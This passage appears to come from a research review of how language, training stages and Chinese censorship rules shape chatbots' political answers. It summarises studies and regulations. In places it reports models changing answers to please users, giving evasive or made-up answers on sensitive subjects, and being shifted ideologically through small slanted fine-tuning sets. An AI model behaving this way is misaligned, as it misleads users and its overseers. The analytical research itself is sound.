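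### Changes in translation

A translated question may not mean quite the same thing as the original. The Chinese word for "propaganda", for example, can also mean ordinary publicity. If a translation makes a statement milder, a model might agree with it more even if its view of the subject is the same in both languages.

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the political compass test to five models in English, Spanish and French. They compared every pair of models on each of the test's two scales to see which model was further left or more libertarian. On each scale, four or five of the ten pairs changed order when the test was in Spanish or French instead of English, although in some of those pairs the two models had almost the same score.

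The team then repeated the test with independent translations and with paraphrases in all three languages. Differences between languages persisted, so the official translations were not the only cause. But individual differences changed in size, and some reversed direction. A difference between languages on a single questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that a model is more left-wing in one language than in another.

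Waight and colleagues' findings are less vulnerable to this problem because they rest on many questions. For the 37-country study, the researchers also translated a sample of 108 questions into each language and back into English, compared the results with the originals, and excluded languages that GPT-4o handled poorly. They also asked about the United States and China in each country's language. If translation had made questions sound friendlier in the languages of less free countries, answers about the United States should have become more favourable too, but they generally did not. Answers about China did become somewhat more favourable in these languages, which might reflect friendlier coverage of China in those countries.

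Chupilkin's translations are a larger concern. He generated and checked them automatically, which he acknowledges does not establish that they mean the same thing. Removing one pair of statements at a time cannot detect a problem that affects a whole language, such as consistently poor translation into Sango.

### Guesses about where the user lives

A model might infer the user's country from the language of a question and adjust its answer to fit. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, found that chatbots often do this. They gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's system each answer described.

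When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts described the American system and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts described China's. The instruction pushed the models to choose a country, but the pattern also appeared without it. With no added instructions, American models described China's system in 42.9% of their Chinese answers and 0.4% of their English ones. Chinese models did so in 61.7% of their Chinese answers and 7.8% of their English ones.

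A model can assume that a user lives in China without telling them what their government would like them to hear. The explanation that a model makes assumptions about its user also overlaps with the explanation that it reflects its training data. Wang and Suresh suggest that a model may mention American institutions in English because phrases such as "income tax" often appear near them in English text. The model would then be continuing a familiar pattern without explicitly guessing anything about the user. The two explanations differ most clearly if the model has learned to please people from a particular country, perhaps because human raters rewarded it for doing so.

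This possibility weakens several of the comparisons between countries. Waight and colleagues chose languages spoken mainly in one country because text in such a language should reflect one media system, but these languages also give a model the best clue to a user's location. Chupilkin's correlation with public opinion has the same problem, because a model that tailored its answers to the typical speaker of each language would produce a similar correlation whatever views of the war its training text contained.

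A separate test by Waight and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish these explanations. They collected childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive a particular dose. The models gave the American age most often. For doses where the local and American schedules differed, GPT-4o was more likely to give the local age when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. The estimated rate rose from 8% when that share was 60% to almost 17% when it was 98%.

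The team interpret this as evidence that health ministries can influence models through text, just as state media can. Scoring an age in months also doesn't depend on a judge's opinion about tone. But a sensible assistant that inferred where a parent probably lives would also try to give the local schedule. The test shows that models use country-specific information from the corpus, but it doesn't show that they do so without considering where the user lives.

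The training experiment on scripted news is better evidence for an effect of the text itself. Those models received the same questions in the same languages, so they had the same clue about who the user was. Helwe and colleagues (2025) compared the two influences directly by varying the prompt language and an assigned nationality in 15 models. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, changing the language moved political positions about two and a half times as far as changing the nationality. Stating a nationality therefore does not reproduce the whole language effect, although a model may respond differently to an explicit label than to its own guess.

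### Uneven post-training

Post-training may not have the same effect in every language. Companies often have more examples and human raters in English, and research that Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite found weaker safety training in languages with less text. If post-training taught a model to discuss governments cautiously in English but not in Turkmen, its Turkmen answers would be closer to what it learned in pretraining. The opinions in those answers would come from the pretraining text, but uneven post-training would explain why users see them more in Turkmen than in English.

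One experiment suggests that political post-training in English can carry over almost completely to some other languages. Weeber and colleagues (2026) used preference optimisation with only English data to change models' political views. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian shifted nearly as much as those in English. Before this training, the models had already given similar answers in all five languages, differing significantly on only a few issues. Both findings make uneven post-training a less likely cause of large gaps between these languages. They may not apply to Chinese or Turkmen, which share fewer tokens with English and are used in different media systems.

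Post-training could also hide an effect of the corpus, as the small gaps for questions about leaders in Waight and colleagues' 37-country study illustrate. If a model has learned to avoid judging politicians in any language, its answers will be similar across languages even if its pretraining text was not. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could also remove the gap by translating every question into English before the model answers. State-coordinated media in the training data would still affect those English answers. A small language gap is therefore weak evidence that the corpus has no influence. For example, DeepSeek's current model is strongly favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

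### Bias in the LLM judge

An LLM judge may be politically biased. Waight and colleagues reduced this risk by showing the judge both answers in the same language, so that any leniency towards Chinese text would apply to both. They also had three people label a sample of the answers about China and other countries, and used those labels to correct the judge's estimates. The corrected results were close to the originals, and people who compared GPT-3.5's answers had already found the gap.

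The evidence is slightly weaker for the 37-country study. Switching the judge from Claude Opus to GPT-4o made little difference, but both judges could share the same bias. The pattern was also weaker for the Claude models, though still present, when the judge read both answers in the national language instead of English. The display language therefore affects the estimated size of the gap more than the conclusion that a gap exists.

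Other studies did not use an LLM as a judge. Wang and Suresh used human annotators because an LLM might make the same assumptions about countries as the models they were testing. A second person labelled 150 of the 2,520 answers and agreed with the first on 83% of those. Chupilkin asked the models for numerical ratings, which require no interpretation but may not match what the same models would write in a normal conversation.

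### Weak comprehension of small languages

Sango had the most Russia-leaning score in Chupilkin's study. Russia has close military ties with the Central African Republic, where Sango is spoken, and Chupilkin considers the overlap suggestive. But very little Sango text exists online, and a model that understood the language poorly could produce the same score without having been trained on any Russian propaganda.

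The reason is that the models supported Ukraine in every language. If a model cannot tell which side a statement favours, it will tend to give both statements in a pair similar ratings, and that pair's balance will be close to zero. Suppose a model's balance would be −48 if it understood everything, but it rated both sides alike on 43% of the pairs. Its overall balance would be

0.57 × (−48) + 0.43 × 0 = −27,

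which is almost exactly the Sango score. On this scale, confusion looks like sympathy for Russia.

The Central African Republic's balance of −38.3 is the average for its official languages. If those are Sango and French, the French balance must be about −49, which is slightly more favourable to Ukraine than the average country's. French is an official language of many countries, so we can learn little about this one from the French score. But the country would then be at the Russia-leaning end of the list only because of Sango. Mali, the Maldives, Algeria and Laos are also near that end, and the study includes Bambara, Dhivehi, Tamazight and Lao, which all have relatively little text online.

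Weak comprehension does not explain the whole pattern. Russian and Chinese both have plenty of text online, but their balances leaned more toward Russia than Swedish's did. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia had some of the most pro-Ukrainian balances, although few people speak their languages. The correlation with aid, the strongest of the three, covered only donor countries, many of which have well-documented languages.

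Language size does not closely match press freedom either. Among Waight and colleagues' 37 countries, Iceland and Estonia have small languages and relatively free media, while India, Vietnam and Turkey have large languages and some of the lowest press freedom scores. Poor comprehension could explain the pattern they found only if models understood Vietnamese less well than Icelandic.

Researchers could test this explanation by adding pairs of uncontroversial statements, one true and one false, such as "Kyiv is the capital of Ukraine" and "Kyiv is the capital of Poland." If the models separated true from false in Sango as weakly as they separated the two sides of the war, the Sango score would reflect poor comprehension. If they separated true from false well but still supported Ukraine less, the score would be better evidence of a political difference.

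## Do later training stages create the political slant or amplify it?

Chatbots usually lean left on political questionnaires. A model may acquire this slant from its pretraining corpus, and post-training may only make it visible by teaching the model to answer questions consistently. Alternatively, the slant may come from the model's fine-tuning examples and the people who rate its answers.

The second explanation has two versions. Santurkar and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the slant reflects the crowd workers who create fine-tuning data, who tend to be young, well educated and liberal (cited in Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025, *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*). *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues instead that the goals of post-training, such as making a model harmless, overlap with left-wing principles.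 If so, even a politically balanced group of raters might produce a left-leaning assistant.

The answer matters for comparisons between countries. Suppose researchers score support for a policy from −1 to 1, and post-training moves one country's model from 0.2 to 0.6. If post-training multiplies an existing slant, the same training would move another country's model from −0.2 to −0.6, pushing the two further apart. If it creates the slant, the second model would also end up near 0.6, bringing the two together.

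### Left- and right-leaning text at each stage

Ceron and colleagues measured the political text in the training data of three models: Olmo 3, the older open model Pythia, and Falcon 2, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi. They chose models whose corpora overlap as little as possible, so that any similarity would not simply come from shared datasets. From each dataset they took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents, leaving out the code and mathematics sections. Two language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

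The last column of the table shows how closely the positions in each dataset match those of the model at that stage of training.

| Dataset | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
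| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning examples | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

The post-training data contains proportionally less political text than the pretraining data, but that text is skewed further to the left. The share of left-leaning documents is about 40% lower in the fine-tuning examples than in Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus, while the share of right-leaning documents is more than 80% lower. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents therefore rises even though both shares fall.

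The labels are imperfect. On a test set of news articles, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. The models' instructions also defined left and right by the views of American Democrats and Republicans. As a check, the team counted documents from news outlets with a known leaning, and left-leaning outlets supplied at least 80% of them. This check is weaker than it appears because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list leaned left and the team counted only documents that their classifier had already marked as political.

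### Matching the data to the answers

A document can support one left-wing policy and oppose another, so Ceron and colleagues also scored positions on eight policy issues. Four were left-wing policies: a larger welfare state, more environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. The others were free-market economics, tight public finances, law and order, and restrictions on migration. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy. The score for a dataset was

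stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. In the RefinedWeb sample, 2,044 documents supported a liberal society and 641 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.52.

The team scored the models on the same issues by how far they agreed with the 239 policy statements. The statements came from seven European countries' voting advice websites, which help people find the party closest to their views. The Pearson correlation between the political positions in the data and those of the models averaged 0.88. For Olmo 3, the correlation was 0.91 in the base model, measured against the midtraining data, and rose only to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. The base model already took the same side as the finished model on each issue. The team conclude that the match between data and answers is largely in place before post-training.

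The rise in correlation from the base model to the fine-tuned one could easily be due to chance, because each correlation rests on eight points, one for each issue. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, at 0.59 to 0.98 for the base model and 0.80 to 0.99 for the fine-tuned one. The correlation for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, is not statistically significant.

Correlation also cannot measure amplification, because it would stay the same if post-training tripled a model's score on every issue. The small rise in correlation could therefore accompany a large increase in the strength of the model's positions. The positions expressed in the fine-tuning data are stronger than those in the pretraining data, and the difference is statistically significant on five of the eight issues.

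A model can also match its corpus closely without having learned anything specific from it. Based on the document counts that Ceron and colleagues publish, a hypothetical model that took the left-wing side equally strongly on all eight issues would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, which is higher than Falcon 2's. The high correlations mostly show that the data and the models lean the same way overall. They provide little evidence about whether a model copies its corpus issue by issue.

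The pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model that matches its own corpus will match the others too. Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.956, and the Olmo 3 base model correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92. The lowest possible correlation between that model and RefinedWeb, which belongs to Falcon 2, is then

0.956 × 0.92 − √[(1 − 0.956²)(1 − 0.92²)] = 0.76,

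and the highest is 0.99. To show that each model reflects its own data, researchers would need models trained on corpora that disagree.

The results still give some support to pretraining as the source of the slant, because Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 lean left without any political post-training. They also suggest that models from different companies agree because their training data has a similar lean. Falcon 2 comes from the Gulf, but its training corpus, RefinedWeb, is English web text that leans much the same way as Olmo 3's corpus, Dolma 3. The study cannot explain why models from different countries disagree, since it covers only English and none of its eight issues concerns a particular government. Testing whether training data explains those disagreements would require the same measurements on, for example, Chinese corpora and models trained on them.

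### Slant in a model with little post-training

Some evidence of slant before post-training comes from an early version of GPT-3. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues tested it in 2021, before OpenAI had done much to train it to follow instructions (*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, 2026). They asked it to summarize passages from laws, speeches and philosophical works that expressed clear values, and ran each English passage six times.

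One passage set out the principles of Australia's gun law, which treats owning a firearm as a privilege that depends on public safety. A GPT-3 summary of the passage contained a warning that the government would eventually take away every gun and abolish "the right to self-defense", followed by a call for Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the law.

The 2022 version of the study, *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* by Johnson, Panai and colleagues, gives other examples. Angela Merkel's 2015 defence of admitting refugees became a list of statements in favour of limiting immigration. An official French report on secularism became an attack on the French government as undemocratic. Some passages kept their meaning, including a speech by Tarana Burke, the founder of the #MeToo movement, and a UNESCO text about AI and climate change.

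More than 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English, and the researchers attribute the changes to the dominance of American text. This is plausible for the gun law, because the summary reads like a message from an American gun-rights campaign. But the researchers chose passages whose values conflicted with majority opinion in the United States, which made a shift towards American views the easiest kind to find. A speech by Malcolm X, who was American, also lost its message. The researchers present their examples as illustrations, not as a measure of how often this happened. Nobody can repeat the tests, because OpenAI changed the model during them and the original no longer exists.

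Opposition to gun control and immigration is right-wing in American terms, while later chatbots tend to lean left. A base model can produce text from either side, depending on how a passage begins, so this difference does not show that post-training reversed GPT-3's politics.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares how the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B completed 84 sentences. The base model called "Medicare for All", a proposal for public health insurance, a disaster for the American people, and called Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. When a sentence began with the name of a conservative think tank, the base model continued in the think tank's voice. The finished model usually described the subject and listed several perspectives.

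In earlier work, Tam had recorded the finished model's internal numbers as it read 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and found a direction in those numbers that separated Republicans from Democrats. When she scored the 84 prompts along this direction, the scores spanned 1.75 in the base model but only 0.40 in the finished model. Pushing the finished model's internal numbers along the direction could still make it write partisan text again, although sometimes for the wrong party.

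Tam concludes that post-training weakens but does not remove a partisan structure that the base model already has. This is a third possibility besides creating a slant and amplifying one. She acknowledges that the base model's scores on the direction may not measure partisanship in the same way as the finished model's, because she found the direction in the finished model.

She also suggests that the left-wing lean in other studies may come from tests that force a model to agree or disagree. Some support comes from *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025), which let models decline to take a position and found that unmodified models often avoided ideological questions instead of choosing a side. But the format cannot explain all of the lean, because when Weeber and colleagues asked two models to write opinionated summaries about policy, the texts still leaned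 left.

### Small sets of fine-tuning examples

Developers can change a model's politics with very little fine-tuning data. In an early demonstration, *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions with politically slanted answers. The training also shifted answers on subjects the examples did not cover. In one case, a model trained on right-wing answers about another subject moved to the right on guns. As few as 100 examples could shift a model across topics, and the effect persisted when only 2% of the fine-tuning data was slanted.

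Fine-tuning also works better than telling a model which ideology to adopt. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained three models to express positions ranging from the progressive left to the conservative right. Fine-tuning made the models much better at this, while explicit prompts added only small improvements.

These experiments show what developers could do if they tried. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of ordinary fine-tuning data that nobody designed to be political. They trained base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on two popular datasets: the English part of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that a language model generated.

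At regular points during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the subject. The researchers then calculated

drift = average probability at the end of a stage − average probability at the start.

Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat made it 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration, with most of the change coming in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca made neutral answers only 1 point more likely, but supportive answers 15 points more likely. These shifts reflected the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

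This comes close to testing the same post-training on models from two countries, because Llama is American and Qwen is Chinese. Both became more neutral on immigration after fine-tuning on WildChat and more supportive after fine-tuning on Alpaca. For these subjects, the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than any difference between the two companies' pretraining corpora. However, the questions were in English, and the result may not apply to answers about China's government.

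The WildChat result also shows that one company's choices can spread to another's model. GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers, and a model trained on its conversations learned to do the same.

### When preference optimisation changes a model's politics

Preference optimisation usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues continued training their models on two standard sets of preference pairs, using three different methods, and describe the resulting changes as minimal. In one set of results, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 1 to 27 points, depending on the subject and the method. The 27-point rise is larger than Alpaca's 15-point effect on immigration, so not every change was minimal.

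The formula for DPO, one of the three methods, helps to explain why the effect is often small. If A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))]).

Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when A becomes more likely relative to B. If both answers support immigration and A is simply clearer, the model learns to write more clearly without necessarily changing its position. The researchers found that most pairs in the standard datasets also differed mainly in style.

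They then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they trained the smaller Llama model to prefer the supportive answers, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 towards support on immigration. The same data had almost no effect with PPO, a method that penalises the model for moving far from its earlier answers. DPO also found it harder to reverse a position than to strengthen one, because its formula compares each answer with what the model would have written before. In this experiment, preference optimisation tended to amplify what supervised fine-tuning had taught.

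Preference tuning does not always play a secondary role. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a preference for harmless options through the training of Olmo 3.1. In the version built for conversation, the preference did not change during supervised fine-tuning, then jumped during direct preference optimization (DPO). In a version of Olmo 3 built for reasoning, it stayed near the base model's level throughout training. The conversational model's preference pairs compared ways of treating a user, while the reasoning model's pairs compared the quality of reasoning. This fits the finding that the content of the pairs matters more than the stage at which a developer uses them.

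Other kinds of bias hardly change during these stages. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a small Olmo 2 model had an overall stereotype score of 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 late in reinforcement learning. A result for one kind of bias is therefore poor evidence about where another comes from.

### Steering in English affects other languages

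Weeber and colleagues also used strongly contrasting pairs in their English-only political training, which shifted answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian nearly as much as in English. Before training any models, they gave 15 finished ones the 239 policy statements in all five languages. Only six answered consistently enough across different wordings for the team to analyse their views. Those six showed few differences between languages, such as stronger support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

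The team then took 10,000 statements from English-language party manifestos, half left-wing and half right-wing, and turned them into 20,000 pairs in which the model had to choose between agreeing and disagreeing. To move a model to the left, they marked agreement with left-wing statements and disagreement with right-wing ones as the preferred answers, and they reversed the labels to move it to the right. Because the statements were balanced, a model could not succeed simply by agreeing more often.

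Both trained models, Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, shifted in the intended direction on most issues. Training them toward the right had a larger effect because they already leaned left.

The shift was less complete when the models wrote opinionated summaries. The versions trained on right-wing positions leaned less to the left than the originals, but most still leaned left. The training and the main test both used agree-or-disagree questions, so the models may have partly learned how to answer that kind of question.

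These results make it harder to attribute all similarities between a model's answers in different languages to pretraining. If a company does most of its post-training in English, its model could give similar answers in German and Spanish even if German and Spanish web text differ politically. The team could not tell whether English post-training or the large amount of English in the pretraining corpora had made the original models so consistent.

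Differences can be larger outside these five languages. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports models' average political scores in many languages, based on 62 statements in each. Its 95% confidence intervals all overlap for the five languages that Weeber and colleagues tested. But while the average was −1.10 in English, it was −2.49 in Portuguese, −2.17 in Persian and 1.22 in Northern Sotho, a South African language. Portuguese is also a Western European language, so shared culture does not guarantee similar answers. These scores come from existing models, so they do not show whether new political training in English would affect Persian less than German.

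### Faint traces in base models

Post-training can seem to create a bias or to amplify one, depending on how researchers look for it. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines models that change their answers because of a hint in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion. In four of the five model families it covers, base models did this only 0.2% to 4% as often as the finished versions. If researchers looked only at the answers, post-training would seem to have created almost all of the bias. But the base models already had a weak version of the same pattern internally, and post-training made it three to five times stronger.

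A political slant could develop in the same way. Bladon and Bent left this possibility open when the Qwen 2.5 base model scored close to neutral on China in their multiple-choice test.

Post-training can also affect later base models. The developers of Qwen 2.5 used post-trained versions of Qwen 2 to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Any political slant that Qwen 2 acquired in post-training could therefore have entered Qwen 2.5's pretraining data. Researchers who compared the Qwen 2.5 base model with its post-trained version would then attribute that slant to pretraining, even though it originated in Qwen 2's post-training.

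## How much of the gap between Chinese and Western models comes from censorship?

The Chinese government requires companies to keep certain political content out of their public chatbots' answers. If this requirement explains why Chinese models answer differently from Western ones, the gap should be widest on subjects the government censors, and it should appear whatever language the user writes in. Pan and Xu tested both predictions, defining censorship as restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out.

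In 2023, they queried three Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot) and compared them with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2. In 2025, they added a fourth Chinese model, DeepSeek, and GPT-4o. Each of their 145 prompts asked the model to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. Of the subjects, 74 came from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, 57 from Human Rights Watch reports on China, and 14 from events that censors had removed from social media.

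The researchers held 100 conversations with nearly every model, asking all the questions in random order each time. They did this in Chinese and, except with Ernie Bot, in English. They marked 30 of the 145 subjects as less sensitive because the Chinese government allows some public discussion of them or publicises its own account. The 30 include Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

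The table shows the results for Chinese prompts. The answer lengths are in characters, exclude refusals and average the settings the researchers tried.

| Model | Refusals | Answer length, all questions | Answer length, less sensitive questions | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 337 | 422 | +25% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 406 | 591 | +46% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 247 | 322 | +30% |
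| ChatGLM | 10% | 447 | 457 | +2% |
| Llama 2 (both versions) | At most 2.8% | 323 | 327 | +1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 516 | 546 | +6% |
| GPT-4 | At most 2.8% | 386 | 415 | +7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 982 | 1,114 | +13% |

Pan and Xu note that the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even when refusals were excluded, but much of that difference comes from GPT-4o, which writes long answers on every subject. Without it, the American models average 387 characters and the Chinese ones 359. The last column is better evidence because it compares each model with itself. Three of the four Chinese models wrote much more when the subject was less sensitive, while the American models' answers changed relatively little in length. Those three models therefore seem to limit what they say on sensitive subjects even when they don't refuse to answer.

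The researchers also counted answers that missed every key fact. These made up 6% to 10% of answers from the American models, 8% from BaiChuan and ChatGLM, and about 22% from DeepSeek. Some disputed the question, as when one model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others made up facts, as when a Chinese model asked about "the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo" described a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The answer about Wei resembles a trained evasion, but the one about Liu could come from a model that had read almost nothing about him. Pan and Xu acknowledge that sparse training data can produce such errors.

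### Does the small language gap rule out training data?

Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, as they would expect if censored Chinese text had shaped the answers. But this difference was much smaller than the difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models. This is their main reason for concluding that training data may contribute to the Chinese models' high refusal rates but cannot fully explain them.

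Suppose a Chinese model refuses 36% of questions in Chinese and 28% in English, while an American model refuses none in either language. If the Chinese model learned to refuse only from Chinese-language training text, and relied on English text to answer in English, its refusal rate in English should be close to zero, so the 28% must have another explanation.

The argument is evidence against one version of the training-data explanation, in which ordinary Chinese web pages teach a model to avoid politics. The American models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are further evidence against it, because they had learned enough from Chinese text to answer in Chinese and refused none of the questions.

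Comparing a model's answers across languages works less well when the developer has filtered the training data. If a company removes pages about a protest in both Chinese and English, its model will know little about the protest in either language, so the gap between languages will be small. If the model then briefly replies that it does not know, Pan and Xu's method counts that as a refusal.

The translations may also have narrowed the gap between the two languages. Pan and Xu wrote the prompts in Chinese, and some of the English versions are blunter. The Chinese prompt about the famine of 1959 to 1961 uses the official phrase "three years of difficulty", while the English one says "the Great Chinese Famine". "The June Fourth incident" became "the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre". If the stronger wording led models to refuse more often in English, equivalent wording would have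 produced a larger gap.

The less sensitive questions are meant to rule out other explanations, such as weaker technology or different customers. Chinese and American models differed much less on these questions, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely cause. But this control does not separate the effect of censorship law from the effect of training data. Pan and Xu checked their choice of less sensitive subjects by confirming that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information about them, and subjects that pass this test also have plenty of text on the Chinese web. The sensitive subjects are both forbidden and poorly documented there, so either cause could produce the larger gap on sensitive questions.

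BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests, but it refused few questions about leaders and policies. Official wording is especially common in web pages about leaders, so this is slight evidence that exposure to state-coordinated media does not by itself make a model refuse. It may instead make the model answer favourably, which a count of refusals cannot detect.

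Pan and Xu found that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study released before China's chatbot rules took effect in August 2023, had by far the lowest refusal rate of the four. Its answers were almost as long on sensitive subjects as on others. The rules could explain these results, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain them.

The questions are now more than three years old, and most of the models date from 2023. The researchers also chose subjects because the government had suppressed them. Their figures show a large effect on those subjects, but we can't use them to estimate how much of the difference on everyday political questions comes from censorship.

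### What Chinese rules require at each stage

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 7, which covers pretraining and later training, calls for lawful sources and for data that is truer and more accurate, objective and diverse, but does not mention political views.

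If a model produces illegal content after launch, Article 14 requires the provider to stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The authorities can also require a company to explain where its training data came from and how it labelled the data.

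The 2025 national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China contains the technical detail. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it. The standard's limit on illegal content in each data source is the first of several checks.

| Stage | Requirement or recommended test |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Sample each source before and after collection; combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably" |
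| Filtering the corpus | At least 96% of a manual sample and 98% of an automated sample must be acceptable |
| Post-training | Correct safety problems with targeted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other methods |
| Testing the model | At least 90% of answers must be acceptable; the model should refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and at most 5% of permitted ones |
| Running the service | Screen what users type; suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited content |

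The standard's 90% test applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a company can't pass by attaching a filter to an otherwise unrestricted model. It has to change the model itself, through the corpus, post-training or both. The test questions must also cover every language the service supports. A company that follows the standard would therefore produce a model with similar restrictions in Chinese and English, which is the pattern Pan and Xu found. The small gap they found between languages is good evidence that the developer controls the model's answers, but poor evidence that it does so after pretraining.

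The regulator's reports describe controls on both training data and output. Pan and Xu quote a 2025 account of a campaign in Beijing, which said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages, and that two other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports the regulator as saying that the companies behind Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao had tightened their review of training data and output. The stated targets of the campaign Xinhua covered were false information, impersonation, vulgar or violent content and harm to children, so the tighter review may not have been mainly political.

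Registration gives the government regular contact with many developers. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Pan and Xu cite an official figure of 238 services for 2024 alone.

Censorship and training data partly overlap as explanations. When a developer deletes pages that criticize the government to comply with the law, the government influences the model through the model's pretraining corpus.

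### Filters on the service and restrictions in the weights

Anyone can download an open model's weights and run it without the company's filters. If the model still refuses a question it refused on the company's website, the restriction is in the weights. If it answers, the refusal on the website probably came from a filter or a system prompt.

Pan and Xu did not make this comparison. They queried the models through programming interfaces, where a provider can also block questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and the researchers think nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may be the reason. That refusal looks more like the result of a crude filter than something a model would learn from text. In manual tests, they also found that Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history.

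In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied what they call local censorship in DeepSeek-R1. They examined how it varies with topic, wording and language, and proposed ways to bypass or remove it. They conclude that choices made during training or alignment probably shaped it. This places at least some of the censorship in the model, but doesn't establish whether a filtered corpus or later fine-tuning caused it.

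The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives figures for DeepSeek models running outside the company's own service. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, accessed DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 through Google's cloud platform in March 2026. The servers were mostly in the United States, the questions were in English, and the researchers had turned off Google's optional content filters.

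The Board asked the models whether Chinese leaders and institutions had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. DeepSeek-V3 gave an opinion in 60 cases and favoured the Chinese side in all of them. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the Chinese side in 84% of its 56 opinions, compared with 2% for Grok 4 Fast and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4. A filter on DeepSeek's own website could not have caused this difference.

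It is harder to say which stage of training is responsible. DeepSeek-R1 was also favourable to Cambodia's leaders and institutions in 67% of its opinions, but to Turkey's in only 2%. Chinese law gives DeepSeek no obvious reason to protect Cambodia's government more than Turkey's. Cambodia is a close partner of China, and friendly coverage in Chinese news might explain the difference. This is only a hint that the pretraining text matters, because it rests on about 55 opinions on each country and three kinds of question.

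### Knowledge that the answers leave out

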